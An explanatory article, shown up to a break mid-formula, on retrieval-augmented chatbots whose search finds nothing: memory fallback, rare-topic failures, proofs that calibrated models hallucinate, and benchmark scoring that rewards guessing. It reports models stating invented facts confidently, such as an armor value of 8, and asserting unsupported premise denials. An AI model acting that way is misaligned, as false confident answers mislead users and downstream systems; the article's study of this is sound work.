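# When a chatbot's search finds nothing: answers from model memory, the risk of hallucination, and how to detect it

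## What happens when a chatbot's search finds nothing useful?

In a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called the retriever searches a set of documents and gives the passages it finds to a large language model, called the generator, which writes the answer. Companies use RAG because a language model on its own has only what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights don't change after training, so they contain nothing about later events and usually nothing about a company's private files.

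Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a language model with 400 million parameters, also called weights, to a searchable index of Wikipedia. They called what the model had stored in its parameters "parametric memory". A RAG system's answer can therefore come from the documents or from the model's parametric memory.

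Memory fallback means answering from parametric memory because the retrieved passages lack the answer. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy text from the passages would have scored zero. In the other 88.2% of cases, the system's answer did not match the reference answer, but a user would have seen the same sort of short, fluent reply.

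### One question from start to finish

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses the wiki of the video game Minecraft to test how a system handles questions its documents don't cover. In one question, a player riding a horse wants to know how many points of protection copper horse armor would give. The correct answer is four, but the system's documents don't cover this armor, because the collection stops at 31 March 2025 and the wiki's page on it dates from 29 July 2025.

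Before a user asks a question, a program cuts the documents into short passages, or chunks, because whole documents are too long and too mixed in subject to search well. Thakur and colleagues cut 2,642 wiki pages into 11,612 chunks of at most 1,500 characters. Neighbouring chunks share 250 characters, so a cut is less likely to separate a sentence from the text that explains it. Chunk sizes vary. Lewis and colleagues used 100 words, and the default in OpenAI's *Vector Stores* reference is 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with an overlap of 400.

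Next, a separate model turns each chunk into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When the player asks a question, the system embeds that too. Elastic, the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch, tells its users to embed questions and documents with the same model because vectors from different models are not comparable.

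The retriever then measures how close the question is to each chunk. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the chunk's. The retriever sorts the chunks by this score and keeps the top k, where k is a number the designer picks in advance. Thakur and colleagues set k to five and combined the embedding search with a keyword search. For the copper question, their retriever found material about horses and leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor.

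The system now builds the prompt, the text that the model will read, from the five chunks, the question and some instructions. Under these instructions, the model may use the chunks, should cite its sources, and must decline with a set sentence if it cannot find the answer in the chunks or in its own knowledge. The model can therefore draw on parametric memory. It then writes the answer one token at a time.

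Documents and memory can mix within a single phrase at this stage. Lewis and colleagues built one version of their system that let them see how much each retrieved document contributed to each token. When the system wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, a document that mentioned the novel strongly influenced the word "Sun", but after that the influence evened out across the documents. The researchers suspected that the model had the rest of the title in its weights, so they gave the opening words to the language model alone, with no documents, and it completed the title. A system that pastes all its chunks into one prompt does not produce these figures for each document, and its output does not mark which words came from the documents and which came from memory.

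### Why the search does not come back empty

A web cache, which stores copies of pages, reports a miss when someone requests a page it does not have. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this with search by meaning, which returns a set number of top-ranked passages, k, even when the collection does not contain the answer. Every passage has some degree of similarity to every question, so a ranked list always has a top five. Elastic warns in its documentation that its nearest-neighbor search "always tries to return k nearest neighbors". If a filter has removed all the relevant documents, the search returns irrelevant ones, however dissimilar they are to the question.

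Retrieval scores are of limited help because many of them are relative. In the original RAG system, the probability of retrieving passage z for question x was proportional to exp(d(z) · q(x)), where d(z) and q(x) are the vectors for the passage and the question. Because the probabilities add up to one, a passage could get a high probability by scoring higher than the others, even if none of the passages had much to do with the question.

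Thakur and colleagues' retriever goes further and discards the similarity scores when it merges the results of its two searches. Each search returns its 20 best chunks, and a chunk in position r gets 1/(60 + r) from each list it appears on. A chunk at the top of both lists therefore scores 2/61, or about 0.033, whether it answers the question exactly or is only the best of a poor selection.

Designers can set a minimum similarity score below which the system drops a passage. Elastic and OpenAI's file search tool both offer this setting, but OpenAI's documented default is a minimum score of zero with up to 20 chunks in the prompt, so the tool discards nothing for a low score unless a developer changes the default. A cut-off can remove passages on the wrong subject, but it is much less useful for the question about copper horse armor. The score measures closeness in meaning, and a passage on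 diamond horse armor is close in meaning to that question. Such a passage is a near-miss because it is on the right subject but lacks the fact the user asked for.

### Relevant passages and sufficient passages

The system needs to check whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context C, meaning the retrieved text, as sufficient for a question Q if and only if there is some answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C. In plainer terms, the passages must contain everything needed for a definite answer. If they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, the context is insufficient.

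*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, by two of the researchers (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), uses a trivia question to illustrate how sufficiency differs from relevance. The question asks which famous laboratory had a room 404 that housed a central database of error messages and gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. One passage places the room at CERN, the European physics laboratory, so it is sufficient to answer the question. Another explains that a 404 error means the server cannot find the page, perhaps because the address was mistyped or the page was moved. That passage is clearly relevant, and a retriever should rank it highly, but it is insufficient because it does not name the laboratory.

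A program can test for sufficiency without knowing the correct answer, so it can run the test while a user is waiting. A sufficient passage can still be false. The CERN passage would be sufficient even if the story about the room were a legend, because sufficiency depends only on what the text supports.

The test is also stricter than a search for likely words. A passage placing Ali in Paris is not sufficient to answer "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Answering a question may also require several passages together. Chen and colleagues use the question of when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director as Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his birth year, 1969. If a passage about an award the film won replaces the second, the prompt is still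 about *Parasite* but no longer contains the answer.

### Four possible cases

A chatbot can still answer correctly when its search returns insufficient passages, because the model may have the fact in memory. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions into four groups by where the answer can be found.

| | Answer in parametric memory | Answer not in parametric memory |
|---|---|---|
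| **Answer in the passages** | Either source can supply it | The passages supply what the model lacks |
| **Answer not in the passages** | Memory fallback can give a true answer without support | **Neither source has it, so the system should abstain** |

To find out what the model had in memory, the researchers asked it each question several times without any passages, and counted the fact as stored if the share of correct answers passed a threshold. They then checked whether the top three Wikipedia passages contained the answer. With Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, 1,159 of 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions (32%) fell into the bottom right cell. Newer models and better retrievers would give different numbers, but nobody had picked these questions to be unanswerable.

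The bottom left cell is debatable. Sun and colleagues want the model to answer there, and treat "I don't know" as overly cautious. Thakur and colleagues also accept answers from the model's own knowledge. An employer whose chatbot is supposed to answer only from the staff handbook would disagree, since general knowledge about sick pay may be wrong for that workplace. Sun and colleagues are stricter about the bottom right cell, where they trained their model to prefer "I don't know" even to the correct answer, reasoning that rewarding a correct answer with no evidence behind it could encourage guessing.

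### Unsupported answers and false answers

A grounding violation is an answer that the documents do not support, whether or not it is true, while a factual hallucination is a false statement presented as fact. If the passages name the director of *Parasite* but give no birth year, and the model supplies 1969 from memory, the answer is a grounding violation even though it is true. Conversely, a model that repeats an error from a document makes a false statement that the document supports.

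Chatbots often give correct answers that the retrieved text doesn't support. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. They attributed most of these correct answers to facts the models had learned in training. Some were lucky guesses, for example on yes-or-no questions, where a guess has an even chance of being right. In other cases the passages contained part of the answer and the model recalled the rest. One passage, for instance, listed the actresses in a film, and the model had to remember what one of them had played on television. A user who checks a few such answers and finds them correct may then trust the system on questions where the model has no such knowledge.

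The copper horse armor question belongs in the bottom right cell of the table. The documents stop too early, and Thakur and colleagues found no evidence that the models had learned the later wiki pages in training. Three models gave three different kinds of reply:

- Gemma 4 31B abstained. It replied that the context did not contain the answer, and that it would need to know whether copper horse armor exists, since the text listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond.
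- Qwen3 32B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched on, replied that copper horse armor is "not a recognized item in the game" and so would give 0 points. It then offered the figure for golden horse armor, which is 7.
- Llama 3.3 70B replied that copper horse armor gives 8 points. It had no retrieved passages for this attempt, so the number came from the model alone. When it had the passages, it abstained.

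The reply from Qwen3 is a premise denial, an unsupported assertion that the thing the user asked about does not exist. It turns a gap in the documents into a claim about the game, although it may look cautious because it doesn't invent a fact about copper armor. The claim would have been true in March 2025, but the model could not check whether it was still true when the player asked. A player who had the armor would notice the mistake, but someone asking about a law passed last month might not. Thakur and colleagues point out that the risk is greater when another AI system reads the reply and acts on it. For this reason, they score premise denials separately from abstentions across the 27 models they test.

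Llama's figure of 8 is a familiar kind of factual hallucination. It is the hardest of the three for a user to question because it looks exactly like a correct answer.

### The risk as a product

Three things have to happen before memory fallback produces a false answer. The passages have to be insufficient, the system has to answer anyway, and what the model takes from memory has to be wrong. The overall risk for a question is the product of the three:

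**P(context insufficient) × P(system answers, given that) × P(memory is wrong, given that it answers)**

The last probability applies to cases where the system answered despite insufficient context. The formula leaves out the mistakes a model also makes when the passages are sufficient. Later sections cover these factors.

Counts from Sun and colleagues show roughly how these factors combine. On Natural Questions, the passages lacked the answer for 35% of questions, and Llama 3 8B had no reliable memory of the answer in 90% of those cases. If the system always answers, the risk is about 0.35 × 1 × 0.90, or 32%, where the 1 is the probability that it answers. Two of the training methods that the researchers tested, both meant to help models cope with poor passages, did produce models that never abstained. If a system declined a random half of the questions whose passages lacked the answer,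 the risk would halve.

The search did worse on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where the passages lacked the answer for 42% of questions. But the model had memorised more of the facts, so the third factor fell to 63%, which brings the risk down to 26%. An organisation that objects to any unsupported answer, true or false, can leave out the third factor. TriviaQA then becomes the riskier dataset, at 42% against 35% for Natural Questions.

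## Why do rare topics defeat both the search and the model's memory?

The Natural Questions dataset, on which the risk estimates are based, consists mostly of questions about well-known subjects, as Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) point out in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. Chatbot users also ask about small towns, minor researchers and obscure products. On such topics, the passages are more likely to lack the answer and the model is less likely to have memorised it, so two of the three factors in the risk formula rise together.

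Researchers call rare topics the long tail because a graph of how often each topic appears in text drops steeply, then stretches out at low values. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also uses the term for specialist, cultural and time-dependent knowledge.

### Missing documents and missed documents

A search can fail because the collection has no document on the subject or because the retriever ranks the right document too low. The user sees the same result either way, but the difference matters to whoever runs the system because adding documents fixes only the first problem.

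*Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) gives a rough idea of how failures divide by cause in a system that uses Wikipedia and its companion database of facts, Wikidata, to answer questions about pictures. Annotators sorted 1,200 of the system's failures by hand. In 26.0% of them, the subject was absent from the collection, and in another 12.1% it was there but the retriever missed it. The remaining failures had other causes, such as ambiguous questions. The system's accuracy was 74.3% for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more than 10,000 views a month and 41.2% for those with fewer than 100.

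In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) studied missed documents in isolation. They built a test called EntityQuestions from 24 types of fact in Wikidata, turned into plain questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" They used only facts they could match to a sentence in Wikipedia, so a document with the answer always existed. They then compared two retrievers. BM25 is a keyword method that scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, and DPR is an embedding model, trained here on Natural Questions. The table shows how often at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer.

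| Questions | DPR (embeddings) | BM25 (keywords) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| "Where was [name] born?" | 25.4% | 75.3% |
| "Who is [name]'s child?" | 19.2% | 85.0% |

DPR did well on questions about the most common names, measured by how many Wikipedia links pointed to the subject, and got worse quickly as names became rarer. BM25 was much less sensitive to rarity.

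### Why embedding search loses rare names

BM25 gives a word more weight the rarer it is in the collection. The weight grows roughly with log(N/n), where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose 3 of Wikipedia's 21 million passages contain "Furset" and 2 million contain "born". With natural logarithms, "Furset" gets a weight of about 15.8 and "born" about 2.4. A passage with the surname therefore ranks at the top, although BM25 has no information about who Furset is.

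An embedding model compresses a whole passage into one vector, and a name in the passage affects that vector only as far as the model has learned to tell it apart from other names. Sciavolino and colleagues plotted DPR's vectors and found that the passages answering birthplace questions sat close together, so a question about one obscure person's birth lands near passages about many other people's births.

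To find out which part of DPR was causing the errors, the researchers trained it further on up to 8,000 birthplace questions about other people. Accuracy on birthplaces rose from 25.4% to 73.9%. Training only the part that embeds passages raised it to nearly the same level (72.8%), while training only the part that embeds questions raised it to 45.4%, so most of the problem was in the passage vectors. But in a similar run, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%, and the average over all of EntityQuestions was still far below BM25's.

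Retrievers have improved since DPR came out in 2020, but *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (November 2026) still lists less common names among the known difficulties of embedding search. In *With Argus Eyes* (2026), Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues looked for "blind spots" in eight popular retrievers. They hid the passage for a randomly chosen subject among 799 unrelated ones, searched with a passage about something connected to it, and checked whether the target came in the top 50. Chance would put it there 6% of the time. Contriever, a widely used retriever, found it about 11% of the time, and some newer models did much better. This test is harder than most users' searches because the connection can be loose. For example, a passage on Romanesque architecture is supposed to bring up a particular church. Even so, the researchers could predict fairly well from a subject's vector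 alone how often a retriever would miss it.

Keyword search misses synonyms and paraphrases, so many systems run both kinds of search, as the Minecraft system did. Embeddings miss some variations too. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports a case in which "Esteban Gomez" in the question failed to match "Estevao Gomez" in the document. Another common remedy is to have a language model re-sort the retrieved passages. In *ASRank* (2025), re-sorting with GPT-3.5 helped every retriever on EntityQuestions, but the best combination had the answer in its top passage only 48.9% of the time.

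### How memory depends on repetition

A model's own memory is also weaker on topics that are rare in its training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this by counting training documents. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is approximate, because only about 60% of a sample of 300 such documents had something relevant to the question.

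BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about ten of its training documents covered the fact, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. The rare questions were probably not harder in themselves, because people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on those questions. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a selection of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that many documents had covered in the first training run, which is good evidence that repetition improves recall. Both versions did poorly on questions with few documents.

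PopQA, a test by Mallen and colleagues, has 14,000 questions about 16 types of fact. They ranked the questions by how many people viewed each subject's Wikipedia page in a month, a measure that doesn't require access to the training data. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the far larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, since a model can often infer a person's nationality from their name.

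The same experiments show that search and memory tend to fail on the same questions. Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the top passage retrieved by Contriever and recorded how often that passage contained the answer. Their figures imply that it did for about 63% of the questions GPT-3 could answer alone, but for only 31% of those it couldn't. Search and memory both failed on about 46% of questions, compared with the 38% expected if their failures were unrelated. Part of the overlap may come from the type of question, because a country's name, for example, is both easy to guess and likely to appear in a passage.

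Another likely reason is that an embedding retriever is also built on a language model. DPR started from BERT, an early language model already trained on a large body of text, and *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* cites evidence that this earlier training limits what DPR can find. Both the retriever and the generator can therefore do poorly with a name that rarely appears in training text. As a result, a model's average error rate from memory over all questions will underestimate its error rate on questions where the search has failed.

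When a model gets a rare fact wrong, the right answer is often far down its ranking of possible answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers that small models had given with at least 95% confidence, and checked where the model ranked the first token of the true answer among all possible tokens. For Mistral-7B, the median rank was 6th on TriviaQA and 42nd on PopQA.

### Have larger models closed the gap?

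Kandpal and colleagues doubted that making models larger would ever be enough. They estimated, by extending the trend in their results, that a model would need at least a quadrillion parameters to do well on questions about rare topics. Models have since improved faster than that estimate suggests, although the most obscure facts remain difficult.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on about 1,300 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among open models, whose size is public, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Release date made no detectable difference once Li allowed for size, so a 2026 model holds about as many of these facts as a 2023 model with the same number of parameters. Li argues that better training can fit more reasoning skill into a model of a given size, but a model can't work out the founding year of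 a minor museum from other facts, so it has to store it.

GPT-5.5 answered 67.4% of questions on the second most obscure tier correctly. The best models reached only 22% to 28% on the most obscure tier, and some of their correct answers were lucky guesses. These scores are low partly because Li assigned questions to tiers according to which models could answer them. Li also gave no credit for declining to answer, which makes cautious models look less knowledgeable than they are.

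Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how accurate they were. For 16 of the models, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The coefficients imply that having a tenth as much literature on a topic lowers a model's quality about as much as halving the model's size. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation, so other factors, such as the choice of training data, also matter. One of the researchers co-founded the service that checked the references, and the other four tested its accuracy against human judgments without him.

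The largest tested model of known size was DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million published works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The researchers estimate that a model would need around 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the dropout topic, though this extrapolates the formula well beyond the model sizes they tested.

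Smith and colleagues suggest that a model learns more facts than it has independent directions in which to represent them, so the representations overlap and interfere with each other. The model can recall a fact if its signal is stronger than the interference. Frequent repetition strengthens the signal, and a larger model has less interference. Their data fit this account but do not prove it. When the signal is too weak, the smallest models can still produce what looks like a reference list. Llama 3.2 1B produced nine references on political science, but eight were the same 1971 book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

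*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research study, attributes models' failures on rare facts more to recall than to storage. The researchers gave models the text of a Wikipedia article up to the point where a fact appears, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply it. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read fifth. When asked ordinary questions about the stored facts, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning added 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, which closed nearly half of the gap.

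These results conflict less than they appear to, because they involve facts of different obscurity. Even a little-read Wikipedia page is fairly prominent, while Li's harder questions include computer scientists whose work has only 10 to 50 citations. The best models seem to have trouble recalling facts on Wikipedia, which extra reasoning can reduce. For more obscure facts, storage is still a limit.

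Rare topics do not always lead to more false statements. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the recorded facts about the least popular subjects and 39% of those about the most popular, but the share of its claims that were right hardly changed (76% and 79%). By contrast, *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) found that the factual accuracy of GPT-5's longer texts fell from 0.74–0.88 on common subjects to 0.50–0.63 on rare ones. A model can leave out what it doesn't remember when the request is open-ended, but not when a user asks for one particular fact.

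### A lower limit from facts seen once

Some errors would remain even if a model remembered everything it had read. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". Both proofs concern base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants.

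The argument starts with Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a training set contains ten statements about birthdays. Four give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give a different person's. The share of statements about people who appear only once, called the singleton rate, is 3 out of 10, or 30%. Turing's estimate is that about 30% of further statements from the same source would be about people who have not yet appeared.

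A base model learns to imitate its source, so it will state birthdays for unfamiliar people about as often as the source does. It can't work out the dates, and each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so almost all of that 30% will be false. The model may have perfectly memorised the birthdays of the three people who appeared once. Their number only indicates how many other people the sample missed.

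With probability of at least 99%, Kalai and colleagues' bound is:

**error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and N is the number of training statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, a particular kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. With only ten statements, the third term is about 15 and the bound is uninformative. If δ is zero and the singleton rate is still 30%, the bound is about 25% with 10 million statements and about 29% with a billion. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a suitable algorithm can reduce its error rate to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible for a calibrated model.

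The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The facts are independent of each other, and each possible answer is equally likely in advance.
- The training data contain no errors. Errors in real data would probably make the results worse.
- The questions come from the same distribution as the training data.
- The model is well calibrated. Ordinary pretraining encourages this, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training loss by rescaling its probabilities.

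The bound does not explain every invented fact. Kalai and Vempala note that publications usually appear in many places, such as catalogues and authors' web pages, so there is no statistical need for a model to make up references. The false references that Smith and colleagues collected must have other causes, and limited capacity is a plausible one. BLOOM also did badly on facts with about ten relevant documents, even though such facts are well above the once-seen threshold.

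The calibration assumption is also why the bound does not apply to a system that may decline to answer. A system that replied "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person would make no false statements about them. But it would give that reply far more often than the training text does, so δ would be large and the lower limit would fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise replies that it doesn't know.

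Commercial chatbots have had further training and can decline to answer, although Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual ways of scoring models reward guessing. On a set of long-tail questions in *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 declined 14.7% and got 16.7% wrong, while a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro declined none and got 10.3% wrong.

### New facts and private facts

Both the search and the model's memory can also lack a fact about a famous subject if the fact is too recent. A RAG system has two cut-off dates, one for the model's training and one for the last update of its documents, and the copper horse armor in Minecraft came after both. Updating the documents can fix this, but collections are often out of date. The retrievers in Mallen and colleagues' December 2022 paper searched a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018.

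Errors about facts that have changed are harder to catch than errors about entirely new facts. If a company has replaced its chief executive since both cut-off dates, the passages and the model's memory may both still have the previous one. The context then passes the sufficiency test, and the answer is grounded in a document but out of date.

Private facts may be missing from both the search collection and the model's training data. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A business has many facts like this, such as what a customer agreed to on the phone or why a team dropped a supplier. Someone may have written the answer in an email outside the collection, or in a file the user has no permission to search. Using a larger model trained on public text would not help.

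The model could still produce a plausible answer, because private facts often have a familiar form, such as a date. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

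## Why does the model answer when it does not know?

Passages that don't contain enough information to answer the question do little harm if the system declines to answer, but it often answers anyway. Researchers have found causes in how developers train and test models, how a model's network handles familiar names, and how the prompt is worded. The evidence is strongest for training.

### When a guess pays

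Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, deducts k points for a wrong one and gives 0 for "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − k(1 − p)

Declining scores 0, so answering pays when this figure is above zero, which means:

**p > k/(k + 1)**

When a wrong answer loses no points (k = 0), the confidence threshold for answering is 0, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. When a wrong answer loses 4 points (k = 4), the threshold is 80%, and the model should decline if it is less sure than that. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on average it gains 0.003 points if k is 0 and loses almost 4 if k is 4.

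Most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions and tasks, and found that this was true of nine. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit on a ten-point scale, but its grading guide may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. The researchers also prove that under right-or-wrong grading, declining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the correct answer. A RAG system graded this way therefore does best to guess whenever its search fails.

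Deducting k points for each wrong answer can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, earning one point for each. The first declines the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets four right. If k is 0, the second model leads by 64 points to 60. If k is 4, it loses 144 points for its 36 wrong answers and ends with −80, while the first still has 60.

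Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, scored commercial RAG products, including one made by their employer, CustomGPT.ai, with a penalty of four points for each wrong answer (k = 4). For comparison, they put 1,000 factual questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 three times, with no documents and its reasoning switched off. It answered 28.6% correctly, declined 16.0% and got about 55% wrong. It averaged −1.93 points per question, while declining every question would have scored 0. When it answered, it was right 34% of the time, so its answers would have scored at least as well as declining only if the penalty for a mistake were no more than about half a point. The researchers did not tell the model how they would score it.

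The arithmetic shows what a test rewards, but it doesn't prove that these rewards cause the guessing. Kalai and colleagues note that after GPT-4's first stage of training, the probabilities it gave to its answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but they matched less closely after reinforcement learning. Many things could have caused that change, so a controlled experiment is more informative.

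### Training that removes "I don't know"

In reinforcement finetuning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small Qwen and Llama models this way on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Each problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. A correct answer earned 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0, so guessing could not lower the score.

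The researchers then tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as "where are all aliens located?" All four models declined to answer less often than before the training. In a second version of the training, the researchers replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and gave 1 point for declining those. The table shows how often each model declined the factual questions after each kind of training.

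| Model | Ordinary problems only | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% | 35% |

One of the altered problems shows the difference. Someone erases one number from a run of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, and the problem gives the average of the rest. The original problem also gave the first number in the run, and without it many answers are possible. A model with the ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. With the mixed training, the same model worked out that it didn't have enough information and replied "I don't know".

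Declining could never earn a reward when all the problems were solvable, but with unanswerable problems mixed in, it became the better choice whenever the chance that a problem was unanswerable exceeded the chance of solving it. Accuracy fell by at most 5 percentage points on four sets of solvable maths problems, and by 3 to 10 points on a fifth set that had only 40 problems.

This is good evidence that how training attempts are scored can make a model less likely to decline to answer, because the researchers changed the training and measured the effect. However, the evidence comes from small models trained on maths. The test questions also had no answer at all, whereas a question put to a RAG system usually has an answer outside the documents it retrieved.

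### How much current models differ

Developers can also train models to decline to answer. Google's technical report on its Gemma 2 models, for example, mentions reducing hallucinations with training data that encourages refusals. As one might expect, models from different developers differ widely in how often they guess.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual knowledge that also measures guessing. They work for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A revised version from October 2026 leaves out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives this definition:

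**hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)**

The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly. The table combines November figures from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) with October figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Effort is the setting for how long the model reasons before it answers.

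| Model | Developer | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | 4% |

The rate depends on the settings as well as the model. On the test's current results page, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is only 4% at medium effort.

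A model with a low rate can still give unreliable answers. Suppose one model gets 70 questions out of 100 right, gets 18 wrong and declines 12. Its rate is 18/(18+12), or 60%. Another gets 20 right, gets 8 wrong and declines 72, so its rate is 8/(8+72), or 10%. Yet 20% of the answers the first model gives are false, compared with 29% of the second's. The second model gets fewer questions right, but its rate is lower because it declines much more often. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the results page, at 8%.

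Knowing more does not stop a model from guessing either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it gets about 12% of the questions wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it does not answer correctly. The net score uses k = 1, so a guess raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure.

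How often models guess can change quickly from one generation to the next. In late 2025, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 48%. Those figures come from the original questions, so they are not strictly comparable with results from the new ones, but the change of questions probably doesn't explain all of the fall from 88% to Gemini 4 Argon's 4%.

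The incentives have also begun to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in the firm's overall ranking, and gives 5% to avoiding wrong answers, measured as one minus the hallucination rate. If a model gets half the questions right and gives wrong answers to half of the rest, one more guess raises its total under these weights only if it has better than about a two in three chance of being right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's rise in the ranking to fewer hallucinations.

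AA-Omniscience tests what models remember without giving them any documents. After a failed search, however, the prompt contains several passages on a related subject, so the benchmark's hallucination rate is only a rough guide to how often a model would answer then.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

To decline at the right time, a model needs some internal signal that it lacks the knowledge. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a signal in two small Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters) and repeated the result in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

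The researchers then looked inside the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into a few active components, called features, from a very large set. In all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One unknown-name feature responded to the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" (a film) and "Turquoise Submarine" (a Beatles song), and a known-name feature responded to the real names.

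To find out whether these features affect what the model writes, the researchers strengthened them artificially:

x_new = x + αd

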